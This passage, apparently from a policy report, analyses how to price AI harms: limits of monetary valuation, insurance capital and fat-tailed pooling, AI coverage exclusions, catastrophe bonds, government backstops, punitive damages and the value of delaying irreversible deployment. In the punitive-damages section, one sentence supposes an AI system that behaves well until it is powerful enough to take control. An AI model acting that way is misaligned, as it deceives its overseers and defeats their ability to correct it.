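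Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, including respect, love and use, and that prices are suited only to use. In her view, a worker who takes a dangerous job to feed a family has not put a price on life, and citizens who debate a safety law are answering a different question from shoppers. If Anderson is right, better surveys would not help to price these harms, because respondents would still be answering as consumers rather than as citizens.

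Money may not replace what people lost, even when it can measure the loss. Robert Goodin, in *Theories of Compensation* (1989), distinguishes compensation that lets people pursue the same goals as before from money that only helps them pursue other goals. Insurance money for a stolen car is the first kind, because it can buy another car. The Dutch government offered at least €30,000 to each family wronged in its childcare benefits scandal, which could pay off debts but not give back the years they had spent under suspicion. Compensation may likewise leave a community that has lost its language better off without restoring the language.

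The objection from rights would apply even if money could measure the loss and make up for it. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that protecting health and nature is a matter of rights and fairness, not of what people would pay. The law already treats some rights this way. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes rights that others may buy only with the owner's consent, rights that others may violate if they pay damages, and rights that nobody may sell. A house is usually in the first group, and a vote is in the third. Expected-loss pricing treats every right as if it were in the second group, so an AI company could justify mass surveillance if it expected to earn more from it than it would owe in damages.

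### When a good becomes scarce

Economists can build limited replacement into a price. Sterner and Persson (2008) did this for the environment in *An Even Sterner Review*. In their model, people value both ordinary consumption, C, and a good that money cannot produce, E. The price of one more unit of E, measured in consumption, is

price = [γ/(1 − γ)] × (C/E)^(1/σ)

where γ is the weight people give to the good and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily consumption can take its place. Sterner and Persson use σ = 0.5, which makes the price rise with the square of C/E. If consumption doubles while the good shrinks by half, the price rises 16-fold. If consumption grows by 2% a year and the good stays the same, the price rises by about 4% a year, which cancels out a discount rate of 4%. When they added this effect to Nordhaus's DICE model, it justified deep emission cuts even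 without the very low discount rate that the British government's Stern Review had used in 2006. Drupp and Hänsel (2021), in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy*, found that rising relative prices increase the social cost of carbon by more than 50%.

The same model can be applied to privacy. Suppose γ is 0.1 and both goods start at 1. With σ = 0.5, welfare is

1/(0.9/C + 0.1/E)

and a unit of privacy is initially worth 0.11 units of consumption. The table shows the value of losing part of it, as a share of consumption. The fixed price stays at 0.11 however much privacy people lose.

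| Privacy lost | Value at the fixed price | Most they would pay, σ = 0.5 | Least they would accept, σ = 0.5 | Least they would accept, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 10% | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| 80% | 8.9% | 31% | 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | no finite amount | 16% |

For a 10% loss, all the methods give nearly the same answer. For a 90% loss, the fixed price values the harm at 10% of consumption. But if the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5, people would pay half their consumption to avoid the loss, and no amount of money would compensate them for it. Part of the gap between what people would pay to avoid a loss and what they would accept as compensation therefore comes from a lack of substitutes, as Hanemann showed in 1991, and not only from attachment to what they already own.

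The last column shows how much the compensation for a large loss depends on σ. If consumption can easily replace privacy (σ = 2), 16% more consumption makes up for a 90% loss. Data on small losses can hardly distinguish the two cases, so an analyst pricing a large loss must choose σ largely by judgment. A price based on today's small intrusions will probably be too low if AI makes people richer but leaves them little privacy. The model also assumes that privacy and consumption can be traded at some rate, so it addresses the objection about replacement but not those of Raz, Anderson, or Ackerman and Heinzerling.

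### What happens without a price

Defenders of pricing reply that governments trade these goods against money whether or not anyone writes down a price. Suppose an election agency pays $20 million for a safeguard that should prevent one large disinformation attack, but refuses to pay $400 million to prevent another. It has acted as if preventing an attack were worth between those amounts. Raz could answer that choosing one option doesn't prove it was better than the other. But comparing implied prices can still reveal waste. If a second agency turns down the same protection for $10 million, moving money from the first agency to the second would prevent more attacks for the same money.

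Critics of pricing also recognize the danger of leaving a harm unpriced. In a 2002 article, Ackerman and Heinzerling complained that most cost-benefit analyses are really "complete cost-incomplete benefit" studies. The EPA's recent decisions show how an analysis can count costs more fully than benefits.

EPA (2026) stopped pricing the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in January 2026, but said it would still report emissions in tons. In its analysis of a rule for gas turbines, where the change first appeared, the agency estimated net savings of $34 million to $87 million through 2032 at a 3% discount rate. Over the same period, total emissions of nitrogen oxides could fall by 765 tons or rise by 220. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the health effects are large or small compared with the savings. The agency had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million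 for its 2024 proposal to tighten the standards, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*.

Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that the EPA plans to resume pricing once its models are good enough, but the agency did not apply the same standard to costs. Resources for the Future points out that the turbine analysis has only six lines on uncertainty in its cost estimates, and argues that leaving deaths without a value biases regulators toward rules that are too weak.

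EPA analyzed the proposed repeal of carbon limits for power plants before it changed its policy, so the analysis shows how much the missing price can matter. The *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2025) estimated savings of $19 billion from 2026 to 2047 and also priced the health effects. The Buckeye Institute's *Public Comment on U.S. EPA's Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2025) reports that these came to $130 billion in lost benefits, for a net loss of $110 billion. The institute supported the repeal and objected that the benefits would not have materialized because power plants could not have complied in time.

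The EPA completed most of the repeal in September 2026 and announced savings of $310 billion, about 16 times its earlier figure (EPA 2026). It had warned in 2025 that its modeling was out of date, but a change that large suggests the costs were not much more certain than the health benefits. In November, Resources for the Future estimated that the lost health benefits were worth more than double the savings. It also projected that this repeal, together with finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050.

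Officials can still give weight to benefits that have no price. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from coal plants at an estimated cost of $860 million, although the benefits it could price came to only $430 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. Most of the benefits of lower exposure to toxic metals had no dollar value. The agency has since repealed those limits, and its analysis shows cost savings without any comparable figure for health, according to The National Law Review. Unpriced benefits carried much less weight after the administration changed. This kind of discretion would be a weak safeguard against a threat to self-government, since the officials weighing the threat might be the ones who stood to gain power.

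### Scales other than money

Analysts can also report such harms in their own units, such as the number of people under surveillance, or rank them by severity. Vei and colleagues choose rankings because people who rate AI incidents often disagree about exact scores. Their method ranks political and physical harms as the most urgent. A ranking avoids a false dollar figure, but it can't show whether a safeguard is worth $10 million.

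*R-BED*, the framework for evaluating AI systems mentioned earlier, calculates an expected loss only for harms with a ratio scale. On such a scale, zero means no harm and doubling the number means twice as much harm. Dollars qualify, and so do hours of lost service or numbers of people affected. For these harms, the expected loss from each use of a system is

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of the harm

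A severity rating from 1 to 5 is not a ratio scale, and averaging it can mislead. A system that always causes level 3 harm has the same average rating as one that causes level 1 harm half the time and level 5 harm the other half, even if level 5 means the end of free elections. *R-BED* therefore replaces the average with the probability of reaching a stated level, k:

P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × P(level k or worse, given harm)

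Suppose an AI system that answers questions about voting gives a seriously false answer in one session in 1,000. Safeguards stop nine out of ten of these answers before they do harm, and 5% of the rest reach level 4, which here means they keep many people from voting. The probability of a level 4 event is then five in a million per session. With 100,000 independent sessions a year, the chance of at least one such event is about 39%. An election agency can compare that annual chance with a limit it has set in advance, without putting a price on a lost vote.

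*R-BED* never adds these harms to financial ones, and it doesn't allow business benefits to offset an outright prohibition. It also applies stricter rules to any system whose possible harm is severe or irreversible, even if safeguards make that harm unlikely. This fits the objection from rights better than an expected loss does. But nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions, and someone still has to define the levels and decide how much risk to allow. An agency that sets the limit at 10% a year instead of 1% still accepts more harm in exchange for lower costs, but the public can see the limit and argue about it.

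## What insurers can and cannot price

Insurers pay in money, so they can cover only harms to which a contract or a court can assign a dollar amount. They could compensate a hospital for a week without its computers, but not a country for the loss of free elections. Even when a loss is easy to measure in dollars, the expected loss is only part of the premium, and for a rare disaster it may be a small part.

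### How insurers build a premium

An insurer has to collect enough to cover the claims it expects, its running costs, and the cost of the money it holds against bad years:

premium = expected loss + expenses + r × K

K is the capital the insurer keeps so that it can still pay claims when they exceed premiums. That money belongs to investors who might lose it, so they want a higher return than safe government bonds pay, and r is the difference.

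Suppose an insurer covers a single disaster that has a 1% chance each year and would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. To be sure it can pay, the insurer needs $10 billion on hand, and an extra return of 8% on that capital adds $800 million. Leaving out expenses, the price is $900 million, or nine times the expected loss. It drops only to about $833 million if the insurer counts the premium itself toward the $10 billion.

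A million households that each have a 1% chance of a $10,000 fire have the same expected loss, $100 million, and the same worst case, $10 billion. But if the fires are independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of only about $1 million. Capital of $5 million is enough in all but about one year in 3 million, and it costs $400,000 a year. Each household therefore pays $100.40, compared with $900 if the insurer had to hold the full $10 billion.

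An insurer can also use the same capital to back several large risks. If it covers ten independent disasters like the one above, $10 billion is enough unless two happen in the same year, which has a 0.4% chance. Each disaster then costs $180 million to insure, less than twice its expected loss. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, do this by covering both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes.

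The savings are smaller in practice than this suggests. In *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, Kenneth Froot (2001) examined deals in which the US insurer USAA bought protection against natural disasters. The premiums were well above the expected loss, and the deals did not cover the largest events, even though protection against those is in theory the most valuable. In a later version of the paper, Froot weighed eight explanations for this pattern and found a restricted supply of capital the most convincing.

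### When pooling makes things worse

Pooling lowers the price because the average of many losses is more predictable than a single loss. With a fat enough tail, the reverse is true. The clearest case is a stable distribution, one in which the sum of several independent losses has the same shape as a single loss, only wider. The bell curve is stable, with α = 2, and the other stable distributions have power-law tails with a smaller α. If n insurers each bring one loss and split the total equally, the scale of each share, compared with that of a single loss, is

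n^(1/α − 1)

| Tail index α | Pool of 10 | Pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |

In the top two rows, the mean is finite, and the scale measures how far a share typically is from the mean. In the last row, for losses that are never negative, an insurer's typical payment becomes ten times as large when it joins a pool of ten. The largest of ten such losses is usually so much bigger than an ordinary one that the total is 100 times a single loss, and each insurer pays a tenth of that total.

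*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves a similar result for Pareto losses with α of 1 or below. Suppose two companies each face a loss of at least $1 million, with α = 1. Alone, each has a 50% chance of losing more than $2 million and a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. If they split both losses equally, these chances rise to 64% and 11.5%. Sharing halves a company's own loss but exposes it to half of its partner's, and the added exposure outweighs the reduction at every loss level above the minimum. An insurer in such a pool is therefore more likely to fail than one with the same capital that keeps its own risk, however large that capital is.

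The proof requires losses that all follow the same distribution and are either independent or negatively related, so that a small loss for one company makes small losses for the others less likely. It also covers losses that happen only after a trigger such as an earthquake. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes extensions to losses that follow different distributions. But Chen and colleagues show that the result never holds for losses that vary and have a finite mean. The result also gives a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility no reason to avoid the pool, because their expected utility is minus infinity whether or not they join.

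Insurance policies have limits, so the losses insurers share have finite means. Pooling can still fail for part of the range of losses. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to Pareto losses with a maximum, though it cannot hold there at every level of loss. Whether pooling helps then depends on the size of the pool relative to the largest possible loss.

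*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, describes a market failure based on this. Its model assumes fat-tailed losses and insurers with limited liability, which can lose no more than their own capital. As a simpler example of the trap, suppose 20 insurers have $1 billion each, and each covers a separate disaster with a 1% annual chance of costing $10 billion.

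| Insurers sharing equally | Each one's share of a disaster | Annual chance that they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 1% |
| 5 | $2 billion | 4.9% |
| 9 | $1.1 billion | 8.6% |
| 20 | $0.5 billion | 0.1% |

If all 20 insurers pooled their risks, they would be much safer, because they would fail only if three or more disasters happened in the same year. But a small pool is riskier than no pool, so no insurer wants to start one. Ibragimov and colleagues conclude that insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe even when the market as a whole has enough capital, and that a central agency may have a role in coordinating insurers.

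How often this happens in real markets is less clear. *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) reports that Ibragimov and colleagues found tail indices below 1 for some earthquake risks, and treats the failure of pooling as a real problem for reinsurers. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022) found the same pattern in a portfolio of cyber risks, where a standard measure of extreme losses was higher for the whole portfolio than for its parts added together. But *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) doubts that infinite-mean models matter in practice. The estimates of cyber tail indices are too weak to settle the question, but an insurer doesn't need the answer if it can keep its policy limits small compared with the pool.

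### One model, many customers

Small limits do not protect an insurer if every customer claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a claim. The expected loss is $100 million. If the claims are independent, more than 30 claims in a year would be extremely rare, so $200 million of capital is ample and each company pays about $116,000.

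Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a defect in a model they all use. The expected loss is still $100 million, but about once in 200 years all 1,000 companies claim together and the bill is $10 billion. To survive that year, an insurer needs the same capital as for the single disaster, so the price per company rises to about $900,000. This is a realistic concern because Trout and colleagues found that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments.

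The insurer could choose to hold less capital. European rules require enough to survive all but about one year in 200, so if the shared defect had a 0.1% annual chance of causing losses, an insurer could meet the requirement without holding any capital against it. The cover would be cheap, but it would fail if the defect led all policyholders to claim in the same year.

An AI developer's limited liability also weakens its incentive to prevent extreme harms. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 0.1% annual risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the developer's is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it owns. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and halves the risk, it is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $25 million to the developer. The legal economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem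 in 1986. It also reduces demand for insurance, since a company has little reason to buy cover for losses that would fall on other people after it went bankrupt.

### The market for AI cover in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have begun to remove AI from ordinary policies. Many US insurers use standard wording from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk, which now offers three exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each one removes from a company's general liability policy:

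- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a company's products and finished work.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, and that she expects insurers to start using them soon. Regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen argues that insurers are in effect regulating AI by withdrawing from it, and proposes four government measures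 to build a market in which insurance speeds up AI adoption.

The insurance broker Marsh also objects to broad exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there had been very few claims so far (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, sees most AI risk as a new form of familiar risks and thinks it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a warehouse burns down after an AI system ignores a heat alarm, the insurer and the owner could spend years arguing over whether AI caused the fire. Studer is open to the idea that some risks are unique to AI but is not certain that any are.

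Brokers earn money when companies buy insurance, so Marsh has an interest in wide cover, but the objection is sound. The exclusions remove cover for small, ordinary claims along with enormous ones. If insurers mainly fear many claims from one cause, they could limit the total they pay for AI losses and still insure the ordinary claims. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* suggests another option, based on cyber insurance, in which insurers ask detailed questions about a customer's safeguards and charge less when they are good.

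Specialist start-ups are moving into the gap, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, according to Trout's list. The largest developers need far more cover than the market offers. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes a second person who put the amount much lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of the potential claims. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk."

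Anthropic has already had a loss that its insurance did not fully cover. In 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Its October 2026 share prospectus confirms that insurance did not pay the full amount. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the prospectus also discloses promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

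Anthropic's prospectus also warns that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" either (Zeballos-Roig (2026), *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so the passage is not an estimate of how likely such an incident is. But it shows that a leading developer does not expect insurers to be able to pay for the worst outcomes.

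EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack expertise as well as capacity. More capital would fix a shortage of capacity, but insurers would still need the expertise to decide what to charge.

### No seller and no expected loss

The absence of insurance is therefore weak evidence that an expected loss doesn't exist, because insurers may decline a risk even when they know its expected loss precisely. In the example of the $10 billion disaster, the expected loss is exactly $100 million, but nobody will sell the cover if the customer will pay no more than $500 million. Most private insurers in the United States stopped covering homes against floods in the twentieth century, even though engineers had long records of river levels. The federal government began selling the cover itself in 1968.

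Insurers can price some risks with infinite expected losses, because a policy limit makes the insurer's own expected loss finite. The accidents in the first worked example happen ten times a year and cost at least $1 million each. With a tail index of 0.8 and no cap, their expected annual loss is infinite, but a policy that pays up to $1 billion per accident has expected claims of $159 million a year. That figure is the same whether the worst possible accident costs $1 trillion or $100 trillion, so the insurer and the customer can ignore the part of the tail that nobody can measure. They still need to know the tail index, since an index of 1 would halve the expected claims to $79 million. The customer or the victims still bear any losses above $1 billion per accident.

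Extinction is uninsurable because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. An analyst can still calculate an expected loss if they assign a finite price to human survival.

These cases need different remedies. New investors or a government guarantee can address a shortage of capital, but they would not help with a loss that no amount of money can repair, or one whose expected size depends on an arbitrary cap. For such losses, the best hope is to give companies a reason to prevent them.

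### Catastrophe bonds

Investors already take on some disaster risk that insurers don't want to hold, by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers use these bonds too. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Because the money is set aside from the start, the bond can pay out even if the developer goes bankrupt.

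The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the invested money per year. Investors in catastrophe bonds typically want to be paid the expected loss plus two to five times that amount, and more for unfamiliar risks, so AI Frontiers adds four to six times. This makes the yearly fee 10% to 14% of the invested money. With an extra return of 8%, the premium formula also gives 10%, because a bond, like the insurer in the first example, sets aside the full amount it might have to pay.

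Five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, for instance if governments made the bonds compulsory. That would still cover at most half of a $10 billion loss.

The fee would also rise or fall with an independent index of each developer's safety practices. For a developer with $100 million of cover, a cut in the fee from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. That is a weak incentive for companies that, by AI Frontiers' own account, spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. The audits needed to build the index might do more good than the discount would.

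Someone also has to define what triggers payment. A court ruling is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more computing power than a set limit, allows quick payment, but it might happen without harm, or harm might happen without it. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments over blame but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

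Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes don't move the stock market. A major AI disaster probably would, so investors would lose money on the bonds when their shares were also falling. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could bet against technology stocks at the same time. It also argues that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that catastrophe is more likely than developers assume. But investors might stay away because of the link with the stock market or because the payout trigger was unclear, so a failed sale would be weak evidence about the probability of catastrophe.

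The bonds would put a market price on one layer of loss, up to the amount invested. That price is based on an assumed 2%, and the calculation leaves out losses above that layer.

### Government backstops

Governments can offer much more. Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US law has combined private insurance for nuclear accidents with a limit on the industry's liability. A power plant must now carry $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan cost well over $100 billion, so a similar accident in the US might leave most of the cost for Congress to address.

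The nuclear pool collects most of its money after an accident, so nobody has to pay to hold billions in capital in advance. It also gives every operator a reason to watch the others. An AI pool would have only a handful of large developers to share the cost, and a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI might ruin several of them at once.

Many insurers stopped selling terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer it, and for large attacks the Treasury pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the year before. The program stops paying once total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

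Under similar rules for AI, an insurer with $5 billion in premiums that covered the $10 billion disaster would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the rest, or $2.8 billion in all. The price of the policy would drop from $900 million to $252 million because the insurer would need much less capital. Taxpayers would take on the other $7.2 billion, an expected loss of $72 million a year.

The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for its guarantee, although it can recover some of what it pays out later through a surcharge on policies. If it did the same for AI, developers and their customers would ignore the $72 million and take more risk than if they had to pay it. A government could instead charge little more than the expected loss, because it can borrow after a disaster and doesn't need to hold capital in advance. That is the best argument for a backstop, but it requires a credible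 estimate of the expected loss and applies only to disasters the government could survive and pay for.

### Punitive damages for harm nobody could pay

The law professor Gabriel Weil tries to price the losses that are too large for any of these schemes. After a true catastrophe, victims might find no company with enough money to pay them, or no working court. Weil therefore proposed, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that courts charge for the risk earlier, in cases about smaller accidents. If a developer harms someone through conduct that also risked an uninsurable disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that risk. In its simplest form, the amount is

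punitive damages per case = expected uninsurable loss / expected number of smaller cases

Suppose releasing an AI system carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the release will probably also lead to five smaller accidents that reach court, damages of $200 million in each would make the developer expect to pay the full $1 billion, in amounts it can afford. It would then have a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk.

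This works only if the measures that prevent the small accidents would also prevent the disaster. Otherwise a developer could avoid the damages by eliminating the small accidents, which serve as warnings, and leave the larger danger in place. Weil accepts this and would give heavy weight to the link between small accidents and the disaster when setting damages. He also accepts that the threat of damages deters little if developers expect few small accidents before a large one. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control would produce no earlier cases.

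Existing law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If an accident did $1 million of damage, the $200 million in the example would be 200 times that.

Weil's remedy depends more than any other on the expected loss of the catastrophe itself, because no policy limit makes that figure finite or easier to estimate. A jury would need both the probability of the disaster and its price. If the disaster were extinction, raising Weitzman's price λ from 100 to 1,000 would make the damages ten times as large, and no evidence about the accident would help the jury choose between those values.

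## Harm that cannot be undone and the value of waiting

Insurance, bonds and damages determine who pays for a harm. A regulator can also delay a technology until people know more about it. The usual expected-loss test leaves out this option because it compares allowing the technology now with never allowing it.

Suppose a technology yields $100 billion in each of two periods, but deploying it has a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of $1,200 billion. Deploying now has an expected value of 200 − 120 = $80 billion, so the technology passes the test. But suppose researchers could use the first period to find out whether it is dangerous, without deploying it. A regulator who waits, and then allows the technology only if it is safe, gives up the first $100 billion but can expect 0.9 × 100 = $90 billion, which is $10 billion more than from deploying now.

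With a loss of 1,000, deploying now is worth 100, which is more than waiting is worth. The two choices are worth the same at a loss of 1,100, but a regulator using the one-time test would approve deployment for any loss below 2,000. For losses between 1,100 and 2,000, the regulator would therefore approve a technology that it should hold back.

The result depends on the harm being permanent. Suppose the 1,200 is made up of 600 in each period, and withdrawing the technology after the first period would prevent the second 600. The one-time test still gives 80, but deploying now and withdrawing if harm appears is worth 100 − 60 + 90 = 130, so there is no reason to wait.

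The value of waiting also depends on how much the regulator learns during the first period. If the regulator learns nothing, deploying in the second period is worth 100 − 120 = −20, so it would never deploy and waiting is worth nothing. If tests catch half of all dangerous technologies and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 35. The tests would have to catch 91% for waiting to be as good as deploying now.

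### The economics of irreversible choices

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a wild area that a planner could preserve or develop. The planner can still develop preserved land later but cannot restore developed land. If better information may arrive, even a risk-neutral planner should develop less now than average costs and benefits suggest. Arrow and Fisher wanted planners to subtract the value of the lost options from a project's benefits, not to reject every irreversible project.

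Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Henry studied planners who replace an uncertain future with its average, as an expected-loss calculation also does. Planners who treat that average as certain assume they have nothing left to learn, so they choose irreversible projects too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100 with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773. Building now gives up the option to wait, so the company should count the value of that option as part of the cost.

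Arrow and Fisher measure option value by comparing waiting with and without new information, which gives 90 − 0 = 90 in the AI example. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with the best choice available today, which gives 90 − 80 = 10, the amount a regulator would lose by overlooking the option to wait.

All these planners still average over outcomes, and none needs a precautionary rule. Option value therefore corrects expected-loss pricing without replacing it, but the analyst has to estimate how much people will learn and how soon, as well as the probability and size of the loss.

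### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once

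extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The right-hand side is an expected loss. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors adopt over time. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

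Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Growth is 2% a year with the old technology and either 2.6% or 3.8% with the new one. Full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%. The table applies their rule to the least and most harmful sectors.

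| Growth with the new technology | Least harmful sectors adopt | Most harmful sectors adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 59 |

Faster growth brings the first adoption forward because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner. But it delays the last adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%.

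This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the sector produces with the new technology. If the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could also be right if regulation can prevent misuse, or if early use teaches people how to use the technology safely.

Unregulated companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A temporary ban on the most harmful uses can change which uses come first, while a uniform tax only slows all adoption.

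To apply the rule, a regulator needs to know the damage in each sector, and Carpenter and colleagues question whether anyone could estimate it beforehand. The model's account of learning is also weak when applied to AI. It assumes that every year without a disaster is equally reassuring, but a safe year with today's systems may reveal little about much stronger ones. If new generations of AI kept μ at 20%, the most harmful sectors in the example would never adopt the technology.

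### When only use reveals the harm

The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by use. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period.

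Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. With a 40% chance of harm, the expected damage is 1.2. This exceeds the benefit, so AI fails a one-time test. But if people can reverse adoption, adopting everywhere in the first period produces an average net loss of 0.2 and shows whether AI is harmful. There is a 60% chance that AI is safe and brings another 1 in the next period, so adoption is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in total, and the one-time test is too cautious.

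The table shows the best share of the economy to adopt AI in the first period, ignoring discounting. The last column assumes that laboratories detect half of all harms. The figures are calculated directly from the model's payoffs because two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebra errors.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
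|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more careful. At 35%, a planner who would otherwise reject AI should try it in part of the economy, even though adoption there can't be reversed. In both cases, waiting is better if laboratories can supply the information.

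Gans points out that laboratory tests detect direct effects but may miss those that depend on how everyone responds. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once millions use it. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans therefore recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, and wants institutions and infrastructure that make AI easier to remove.

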